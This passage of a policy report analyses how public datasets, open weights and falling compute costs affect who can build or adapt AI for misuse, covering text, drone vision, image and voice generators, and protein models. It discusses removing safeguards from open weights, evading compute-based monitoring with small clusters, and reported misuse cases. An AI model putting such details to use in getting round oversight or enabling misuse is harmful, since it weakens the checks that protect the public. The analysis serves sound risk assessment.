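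Staff costs are the hardest to estimate. A large run needs people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and the best-funded companies can hire them. These employees also know which ideas have failed, and no published recipe records that knowledge in full. Puro-2B's makers have some of it at their own scale, but they do not claim in their paper that the recipe works for larger models. With larger models, the 32 gigabytes of memory on each card would soon become an obstacle.

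### Wider access and a moving frontier

Six thousand is today's ratio, and both numbers in it are changing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what this does to the spread of AI. They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. One effect is that it takes less money to reach any given level, which they call the access effect. The other is that the same money buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

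If an ability appears only once a model passes a certain level, the companies with the most computing power get there first. Mid-sized companies can afford it a few years later, and eventually individuals can too. By then the biggest spenders have used the same improvements that made it affordable to go further. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at a few large developers, which gives society some time to prepare before those abilities spread.

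This basic version assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone gets each improvement, so it doesn't by itself make the leaders' advantage grow. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 6,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 1.5 points, or eight to nine times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If everyone's training becomes six times as efficient, everyone gains 0.3 points and the difference remains 1.5. This extrapolates a long way from their estimate, but it illustrates why the leaders pull further ahead only if they increase their spending faster than others or keep some improvements to themselves. Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders to do both.

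Current figures clearly support the access effect. Puro-2B's shorter run tied with a model that would have cost 19 times as much, and matching GPT-2 now costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 2019.

Spending by the leading companies has also risen. Anthropic's bill for all of 2023 was $433 million by You's estimate, so the current annual rate of almost $40 billion is about 90 times higher. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI finds that both companies have expanded their computing faster than the world as a whole. A university group with a steady budget can't keep up with that growth, however good the public training recipes become.

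Individual training runs have grown surprisingly little relative to spending. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, from 2023, as the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. If most Claude models of 2026 stayed under 10²⁶, they used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while Anthropic's spending rose about 90-fold. The leaders have improved their models largely through better methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* similarly reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by using a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training.

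More efficient training methods help small groups only if they learn them, and unequal access widens the gap between these groups and large companies. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. They expected advances to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. If that is right, even other large companies don't have all its methods, and a group working from public papers has fewer still.

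In the forum discussion, backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if frontier models need less compute than people assumed, plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips may fail sooner, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough. Nesov replies that newer methods might cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 to a third, which Nesov guesses would still be 10²⁶ FLOP. A secret project with thousands of chips could perhaps manage that, but a group at Puro-2B's scale would still have thousands of times too little compute. Even if the compute requirement fell sixfold a year and all the methods became public, such a group would need about five years to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

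There is good evidence that access is widening and that the leading models are improving faster than before, but weaker evidence on whether the gap in ability between them and small groups' models is growing. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. That score covers only the leading models, and nobody has tracked small groups' models on the same index for long enough to compare.

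For some purposes, a small group's lag behind the leading developers hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues note that in many tasks, better models add little once performance is high enough. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, for example. Once a cheap model is good enough at such a task, the leaders' progress no longer gives them an advantage in it. The same applies to harmful uses that need only modest skill. Defenders' access to better models may help in areas such as cybersecurity, but Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may keep the advantage in others, including biotechnology.

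Their basic version also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption they drop later in the paper because it is plainly false. Alibaba gives away the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Puro-2B came close to matching for $6,900. It also gives away the weights of the newer Qwen3-1.7B, which scores 65.3 on the team's tests, 7 points more than Puro-2B.

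## Why adapting a released model is usually easier than building one

Companies give away models far stronger than Qwen3-1.7B. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these trail the best proprietary models by finding when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

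The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. Even so, a lag of a few months is small compared with the thousandfold shortage of computing power that a small group faces when it trains its own model.

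### Three routes to the same assistant

Suppose a small group wants an assistant that answers questions about beekeeping.

| | Use a hosted model | Adapt open weights | Train from open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $14 per 1,000 questions | About $23 of chip time for one short fine-tuning run, plus the cost of running the model | $6,900 for Puro-2B on its makers' terms, $719,000 for SmolLM3 |
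| Hardware | Any computer | From one consumer graphics card to several servers | Dozens or hundreds of chips for weeks |
| Data | None, or some reference documents | About 1,000 good examples | A trillion tokens or more, then examples for fine-tuning |
| Skill | Writing clear instructions | Ordinary programming, and more for the largest models | Experience with large training runs |
| Resulting capability | The best on sale | From three months behind the best to much weaker | At best, close to small free models |
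| Exposure to monitoring | The provider can see requests and close the account | The developer sees nothing, though a cloud company might | The same as for adapting |

The $14 covers 1,000 questions, with 2,000 tokens for each question, including a page of reference text, and 1,000 for each answer. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, that is $4 for the questions and $10 for the answers. *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026) lists those prices in late October for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released Kimi's weights a week later. Open weights give the user control, but they don't necessarily lower the cost, because anyone who has Moonshot run the model pays as much as for a closed one.

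Anyone who runs a model themselves needs enough memory to hold its weights. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) describes Meta's Muse Glimmer as a model for agents on local machines. It has about 30 billion parameters, which take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each loses some accuracy but reduces this to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one of the consumer cards that the Tsinghua team used for Puro-2B. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even compressed, it takes up 1.2 terabytes, which is more than eight H100s can hold. Two eight-H100 servers would cost about $52 an hour at the rate in the Puro-2B paper.

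A group with little hardware can't run the open models closest to the frontier. In September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index. Limiting the choice to models that run on one server lowered the best open score by ten points, and limiting it to one graphics chip lowered it by 23. Adapting a model is much easier than training one, but many professional developers still find it awkward. Of the 1,411 developers Mozilla surveyed about open models, 27% had difficulty with infrastructure costs, 23% with deployment and 18% with fine-tuning, while only 12% had no major difficulty.

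*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential users into four levels. Ordinary users run models as they find them, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it, and the best-resourced actors have money, data and computing comparable to a model developer's. Because the largest open models demand so much computing and expertise, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk from them. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, which releases the GLM models and so has an interest in the answer. Tse and colleagues also note that a capable team can publish its altered model for everyone else to download, which could put it in the hands of thousands of people who lack the skill to make it themselves.

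The hosted route differs most from the other two in monitoring. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that a developer who releases weights doesn't observe their use by default, whether people run them at home, on a rented cloud machine or through a specialist hosting company. A hosting company knows which models it runs, so it could cooperate with the developer. A group that uses its own machines avoids monitoring by either. This hardly matters to a hobby club, but a criminal may accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy.

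### How little data adaptation needs

Adapting a released model takes relatively little compute because the most compute-intensive learning happened before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses that knowledge.

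Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with five passes through the data, means processing 5 million tokens. By the six-fold rule, this requires 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁶, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 40 minutes of work for the chip from the first section. Alibaba used about 7 million times as much compute to pretrain Qwen3-8B.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time, since a program that adjusts every weight has to store several extra numbers for each. Low-rank adaptation, a popular shortcut, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the corrected table is

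*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The builder trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples a strong model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 requests with good answers, most of them from public websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People then compared its answers to 300 new requests with those of GPT-4, the leading model at the time. In 43% of cases, they preferred the fine-tuned model's answer or found the two equally good. In a separate test on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not clearly improve the results.

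Distillation can be just as cheap. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues gathered 59,000 questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which gives the $23 in the table. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and raised the score to 16, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised it to 11. Thirty questions are too few to settle small differences, but the other 58,000 examples evidently added little.

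Both teams started from models that were already capable. The Pleias team started from a weak model and used about 140,000 examples to get valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The thousand examples in *s1* also came from a much larger set, and Google had paid for the model that generated them. A thousand examples also won't teach a model much about a subject that was missing from its earlier training. If the beekeeping assistant lacks facts, it usually makes more sense to search a set of documents and give the model the relevant page along with each question.

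### What a public pretraining dataset adds

Kapoor and colleagues devised a six-step method for judging the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk of misuse they add beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. The same steps work for a dataset. The right-hand column applies them to FineWeb-Edu and a fraud gang that wants fluent messages to send to its victims.

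| Step | The dataset and the gang |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attacker | A gang with some money and one programmer wants convincing messages |
| Describe the existing risk | Gangs can already write such messages by hand or with a model |
| Describe the existing defences | Spam filters, checks by banks, police work |
| Look for evidence of added risk | A model the gang trained on the dataset would be worse than free ones |
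| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Filters work on a message whoever or whatever wrote it |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Good open weights stay available, and training stays expensive |

The fourth step comes down to a subtraction. For a given actor and purpose,

marginal effect = best(hosted, adapted, built) − best(hosted, adapted)

where each term is the most useful system the actor could get by that route with its own money and skill. If the built model is worse than the best alternative, the marginal effect is zero. Since the free Qwen3-1.7B outscored Puro-2B, a gang that had FineWeb-Edu and the Tsinghua team's entire recipe would still do better to download Qwen. For most malicious purposes that involve text, a public pretraining dataset therefore adds little or nothing directly.

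Public datasets may help a malicious group indirectly by improving the released models it can adapt. SmolLM3's makers, for example, trained it on public data and then released the weights, so anyone can now adapt a model those datasets helped produce. It is hard to tell how much public datasets have helped the strongest open models, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its data.

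Comparisons of this kind also miss risk that builds up slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that successive releases can each look acceptable while together they raise the total risk substantially. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 7% over the one before would almost double it. The same could happen with datasets if each is compared only with last month's.

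Judgements about marginal risk also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used their method to rate the marginal risk from open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could find previously unknown software flaws, so the low rating needs to be reassessed. The method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of, as its designers acknowledge. Still, it is useful for finding weak arguments. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete.

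### When public data makes a difference

Adaptation works poorly if no released model handles the language or type of data an actor needs, which leaves no good alternative to building. The Tamil project was close to this position. An attacker who works in English or Chinese seldom has this problem with text, but someone who needs a model for unusual images or sensor readings may well have it.

A builder might also train from scratch to get a model without anybody else's refusals, but that alone is rarely worth the cost, because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A stronger reason is that a released model may lack the knowledge the builder wants. Tse and colleagues report that models resist harmful fine-tuning much better if their developers filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data. If such filtering became common, unfiltered public text would become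 more valuable to a malicious group, but the group would still have to pay for a model big enough to make use of it.

A group might also build its own model because it distrusts released ones. Anyone who adapts a model inherits its hidden faults, and Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many parties, any of which could insert harmful behaviour. A cautious group might prefer to know exactly what data its model was trained on. But few groups could check a trillion tokens, so a group that trains on a public dataset has to trust the dataset's publisher instead of the model's developer.

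Unlike pretraining collections, small datasets improve adaptation itself. Training on the thousand examples in *s1* nearly doubled a score for the price of a meal, while the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu are no use to a group that can't afford to train on them. For an actor who already has strong weights, the most useful public dataset may be small enough to send by email.

How much a public dataset adds depends on who else could have written it, so its size is a bad guide to its marginal effect. At ten minutes each, a thousand examples take a person about 170 hours to write, or a month of full-time work, and a stronger model could produce many of them in an afternoon. A public set of beekeeping questions saves a club that month. The saving is much larger in a subject where good answers require rare expertise, since an outsider could neither write the examples nor tell whether a model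 had got them right.

### What official assessments say, and what would happen without new weights

In 2024 the NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, examined whether to restrict open weights. The *Public Safety* section of its report found that modifying an advanced open model takes far fewer resources and less technical knowledge than training a new one. It called the marginal risk in cybersecurity uncertain, partly because hackers might see no reason to replace tools that already worked. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency concluded overall that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved.

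In 2024 the NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could no longer rule out meaningful help for novices seeking biological weapons. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations. It says open weights have real benefits, such as letting people with little money adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and that these may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. It also stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that all countries therefore share an interest in managing misuse of open-weight models.

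Governments have so far largely left release decisions to developers. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and let vetted security partners test the model first.

If new weights became scarce, groups could still try to build models from public data. This is the best argument that open datasets matter to misuse, even though they add little today. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that users can't reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and code. Open-weight releases seldom include either, so a group that wanted a more capable model than the last one released would depend on data and code that others had published separately.

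This would help a small group only slowly. Existing weights would stay in circulation, and a home-made model would be worth the trouble only if it beat them. Qwen3-8B, by now an old and modest model, took 100 times as much training compute as Puro-2B. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, a group with a Puro-sized budget would close that gap in about two and a half years. At the 1.57-fold rate from the small-scale experiments, closing it would take about ten years. Matching Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably take much longer.

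The argument is stronger for institutions. The Swiss institutions that trained Apertus have published its data, code and weights. A university consortium or company beyond the reach of a restriction could also train a model on public datasets and publish it, and everyone else could then go back to adapting a released model. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a type of model that another considers too dangerous to release. As long as a few well-funded organisations can train on public data and choose to release the results, a malicious group doesn't need to build its own model.

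## Narrow systems: images, drones and biology

For most text tasks, a group can download a better model than it could build, but many narrow tasks have no suitable model to download. For example, nobody has released a model that spots hairline cracks in one make of pump, so anyone who wants one has to train it. The training takes little computing power because the model is small and learns only one task. The builder is more likely to be short of labeled examples, which a public dataset may contain.

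### A classifier for cats and dogs

Training a program to name the breed of a cat or dog from a photograph is a common first exercise in machine learning. The Oxford-IIIT Pet Dataset, which researchers in Oxford and Hyderabad published in 2012, contains 7,349 photographs of 37 breeds, about 200 of each. A beginner usually downloads a network that already recognises everyday objects, such as ResNet-34, and fine-tunes it on these photographs.

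The six-fold rule doesn't work for such a network, because it applies the same weights again and again across the picture. ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights, but processing one picture takes 3.6 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Counting both, and tripling the total to include the backward pass, gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture. Five passes through the dataset therefore take

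7,349 × 5 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That would take the chip from the first section eight seconds. In practice, loading and resizing the pictures extends the run to a few minutes, which costs perhaps 20 cents. The finished classifier identifies the right breed well over 90% of the time. A nanochat run takes 50,000 times as many operations as training this classifier.

Even training ResNet-34 from random weights costs only about $21 at nanochat's rental price. The model was originally trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection. Ninety passes through them take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or seven hours on the same chip.

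Labelling takes far more work. At ten seconds a photograph, one person would need nearly two years of full-time work to label 1.28 million of them, and would have to know the correct label for each. The pet team avoided much of this work by collecting photographs from websites where owners had already named the breed.

A scarce input isn't always valuable. A hosted model can now identify a dog's breed from a photograph without any training by the user, so the pet dataset has almost no marginal effect by the subtraction in the previous section. Public data can't help with the cracks in the pump either, because no public collection covers them. It adds most for tasks common enough that somebody has labelled examples but unusual enough that nobody has released a good model. Public data also helps when the model has to run on a small device with no connection, which rules out hosted models.

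### Drones that recognise what they see

A drone's vision software often has to meet that last condition. Much of the labelled data used to train such software is public. Microsoft and several universities released COCO in 2014, with 328,000 photographs and outlines drawn around people, cars, boats and other everyday things. Creating it took more than 70,000 hours of paid work, about 35 years full-time for one person.

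Programmers have since trained many detectors on COCO and released them for free, so someone who wants software to recognise cars seldom needs the dataset. A drone owner may not need to download a detector either. Boulanin and colleagues point out that drones for farming and photography increasingly come with software that follows people and objects, and that states and armed groups were quick to use it in war. DJI, the largest drone maker, says it opposes any military use of its products, but fighters in many conflicts fly them in huge numbers.

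Recognition from the air is still unreliable. Most of COCO's photographs show things from roughly eye level, in fair light and at close range. A car seen from above through haze may be a dozen grey pixels, and a detector that was not trained on such pictures can fail badly. Small error rates also add up. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software wrongly reports an object in one out of a hundred, it raises six false alarms a minute.

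Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) quantifies this fall in performance. The company asked language models to write software that steers a simulated drone to a vehicle. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 80% of launches when the vehicle was parked and brightly coloured. Its success rate was 47% when the vehicle was moving, 30% with roadside clutter and changes of speed, and 8% when the vehicle's colour hardly stood out from the background. No model dealt consistently with camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 15% of launches in the easiest setting and 1.6% across all nine settings.

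Those figures come from a simulator, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces tests with real hardware. It also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. The experiment tested how well models write software, so it can't show how much a better collection of aerial photographs would have helped. But it suggests that failures come from the conditions missing from ordinary pictures.

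Much better-funded projects have the same problem. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports that a NATO-backed Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, but the drone depended on a map that a person had drawn.

Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* cites a 2025 count by the conflict monitor ACLED of 469 armed groups worldwide that had deployed drones. A drone steered by a person needs no AI, so the count is weak evidence that these groups use image recognition. The article also quotes the analyst Rida Lyammouri, who says offline AI tools are helping fighters in the Sahel avoid detection and jamming. The only tool it names is Mistral, a language model much better suited to the other uses Lyammouri mentions, such as training material and press releases.

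Myanmar offers better evidence about what limits such groups. According to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*, drones had rarely appeared there before the 2021 coup, but four years later only Ukraine and Russia had more recorded drone events. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, improvised workshops and networks through which groups teach one another. On this account, free instruction helped mostly with building and modifying aircraft. Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reports that the resistance later lost its advantage as jammers and supply problems crippled its fleets and the army bought and used more drones of its own. More training images would not have solved the jamming or supply problems, although jamming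 gives a group a reason to want software that works without a radio link.

The clearest case of a non-state team working on the software itself comes from Russia. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) describes a freelance team that used Claude to design a swarm of small drones. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state. The team had battlefield footage from Ukraine, which has no equivalent in COCO. The useful data in this case was therefore specific to the war, and the know-how came from a hosted model. The design GNET describes is still some way from a working swarm.

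Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a group the company links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for a commercial drone-vision system and spent several days taking it apart. The hackers thought a finished product worth stealing even though they could download every public image dataset.

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, thinks such evidence is too reassuring. Terrorists attack unprotected places and have often accepted imprecise weapons, so a free vision model that would be useless at the Ukrainian front could be good enough for them. Fishman expects attacks of this kind within a few years, and discloses having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. *On the Horizon*, published in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the American military academy at West Point, also argues that inventions from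 the war in Ukraine are lowering the barriers to drone terrorism.

The point about lower standards is a good one despite the accuracy figures from a battlefield simulation, but it applies to finished models. A group that can make do with rough recognition can use a free detector as it comes, so it needs a dataset even less than a group that wants precision. For drones, the limits have mostly been hardware, supplies, and reliability under jamming and in bad conditions. Data becomes the limit for someone who wants dependable recognition of things that ordinary photographs don't show.

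### Image and voice generators

Public data played a much larger part in the spread of image generators. In 2022 LAION, a volunteer group that a Hamburg schoolteacher helped to found, published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. The volunteers took over 50 billion candidates from Common Crawl, scored them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, and discarded about nine in ten. Hugging Face later used much the same method for FineWeb-Edu.

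LAION's volunteers supplied data for the best-known image generator, Stable Diffusion, but did not train it. Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway designed the model, and another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing. Training the first version took 150,000 hours of computing time on NVIDIA A100 chips, which Stability's founder valued at about $600,000. Before LAION released its dataset, only a few companies had picture collections of that size, and they kept them private. The release gave everyone access to the data, but computing was still a limit.

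In 2024, researchers led by Vikash Sehwag at Sony AI trained a respectable image generator for $1,890 on 37 million public images, some of them synthetic. A small laboratory can therefore build one from scratch for less than the Tsinghua team spent on Puro-2B.

James Betker, a hobbyist, had already done something similar for speech. Betker trained Tortoise, which imitates a voice from short recordings, on eight consumer graphics cards at home. The public speech collections Betker used came to about 900 hours, and to get good results Betker added about 49,000 hours from audiobooks and podcasts. Tortoise is probably the closest anyone has come to building a capable system alone with published methods and a modest budget, but public datasets supplied less than 2% of its training audio.

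Most people who misuse image generators skip all of this. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, and adapting them takes very little data. In 2022, Google researchers introduced a method called DreamBooth and showed that three to five photographs of a particular dog were enough for an image generator to put that dog in new scenes, and the method also works on people.

The most serious recorded harm is sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The offenders mainly used openly released image models.

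Researchers have also counted extremist images, and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage reviews their work in CTC Sentinel (2026). One team archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist content, and another found about 8,000 images of Nazi glorification, racism and antisemitism on Telegram channels devoted to them. A study of 286 pro-Islamic State images found that 22% were designed to evade automated moderation. These counts don't show whether the images changed anyone's mind or led anyone to join a group, and sympathisers made plenty of propaganda before they had image generators.

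The effects of fake voices are just as hard to establish. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election, during the pre-election quiet period for parties, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate lost, but Boulanin and colleagues say that people still dispute whether the recording decided the result, and that nobody has firmly established Russian involvement.

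In January 2024, between 5,000 and 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a street magician $150 to make the recording. The magician said that making it with a commercial voice service took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Because the service supplied the model, no one involved had to work with a dataset, a tutorial or model weights.

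It is fair to ask whether the LAION volunteers bear some responsibility for the harm. Without their list, the first good open-weight image model might have appeared later, giving people less time to abuse it. The dataset also did direct damage. Stanford researchers found over a thousand confirmed abuse images behind its links, which led LAION to withdraw it temporarily.

However, companies soon released strong image models without revealing their training data, so open weights would have arrived even without public datasets. Hosted models can cause the same harm on a larger scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. On balance, the availability of public data limited what builders could do in 2022, but it has never limited most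 abusers, who needed only a finished model or, in some cases, an account on a hosted service.

### Models of proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting hidden letters. The patterns it learns help scientists design enzymes and medicines. Genome models learn the same way from the letters of DNA. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes substantial advances with proteins and still-emerging work on genomes.

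The data comes mainly from public archives that scientists have filled for decades. The Protein Data Bank holds the shapes of more than 200,000 proteins and related molecules. Its American operators estimate that determining each shape again would cost about $100,000, which comes to over $20 billion for the collection. UniProt holds protein sequences, which are far more numerous and cost far less to obtain.

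Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the widest survey of such models, covering 1,196, nearly all released since September 2024. Among those whose training data is known, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, the most common source, and 93 used UniProt, the second most common. Universities built most of the models, but companies built more of the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable. About one model in five is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. The most common starting point is ESM-2, Meta's family of protein models, which 58 models build on.

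Most of these models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters, and reported training compute ranges from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. ProtGPT2, from the University of Bayreuth, has 738 million parameters and took four days to train on 128 chips. Evo 2 is at the top of the range, with 40 billion parameters. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, trained it with NVIDIA's help on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from public genomes. By the six-fold rule, this took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 130 times as much as Puro-2B. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars. A determined university group can therefore train a useful protein model, but only a well-funded institution can train something like Evo 2.

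Epoch AI concludes that a lack of data limits biological AI more than a lack of computing power does. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that experts suspect the same, partly because larger biological models don't consistently beat smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* adds that training compute and dataset sizes rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. A shortage of data could explain the slowdown, but so could a shortage of money in university laboratories. One reader of the LessWrong essay, who works in chemical and biological security, disagrees and sees a massive shortage of computing power. No experiment seems to have settled the question.

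Governments have used compute to decide which AI models to monitor. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. For other models the threshold was a thousand times higher. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts what a biological model can do. If data matters more, a modest model trained on the right data could be capable and still fall below a compute threshold.

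Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models, or about 38. Over half of those were frontier language models, which the survey included because they can also help with biology. Excluding frontier language models, the share was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment. An earlier count of 375 biological tools also found safeguards in about 3%.

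The true share of models with safeguards may be a little higher than these percentages. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from published papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, which removes false reports of safeguards but not missed ones. Many of the models predict things like how well a candidate medicine binds to its target, and it isn't obvious what safeguard they would need. The survey didn't test whether the safeguards work.

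Developers also cannot simply copy the safeguards used in chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological models have no representation of what a user intends, so they cannot refuse harmful requests. Most of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who can use it or what data goes into it.

Developers of language models often release the weights and keep the data. Among the biological models in Epoch AI's survey, by contrast, 46% came with their training data and only 23% with their weights, probably because so much of the data was already public. Someone who wants a biological model that nobody has released can therefore often rebuild it, at a cost that a university department could meet. On the evidence so far, public data does more to determine who can build a capable model in biology than in any other area.

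### From a sequence to a working molecule

A biological design model produces a string of letters. Someone then has to turn the letters into a physical substance and test whether it does what the model predicted, usually over many attempts, which takes equipment, materials and trained people. The LessWrong essay, which argues for much more research on the risks of biological models, lists this among the reasons its argument might be wrong, because better design models may add little to the danger of a catastrophe if laboratory skill remains the main obstacle. Fishman, who worries a great deal about terrorists with AI, makes the related point that someone also has to produce, store and distribute a biological weapon.

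The Soviet anthrax plant's five-year delay is a historical example of the same obstacle. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested it directly by asking 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The participants with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It used chatbots from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and didn't test biological design models.

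Those models may matter more to people who can already do the laboratory work. GovAI argues that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill an attacker needs. If so, public biological data is of little use to a gang or a lone attacker but more useful to a group with trained biologists and a working laboratory. Such groups could do more harm, so the fact that there are few of them is only partly reassuring.

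The two positions are compatible because data limits how good the model can be, while laboratory work limits what anyone can do with it. It is uncertain how long laboratory work will remain a limit. The reader who disputed the shortage of data wouldn't rule out that this limit weakens soon, as scientists connect AI systems to automated laboratories.

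## What criminals and armed groups have done so far

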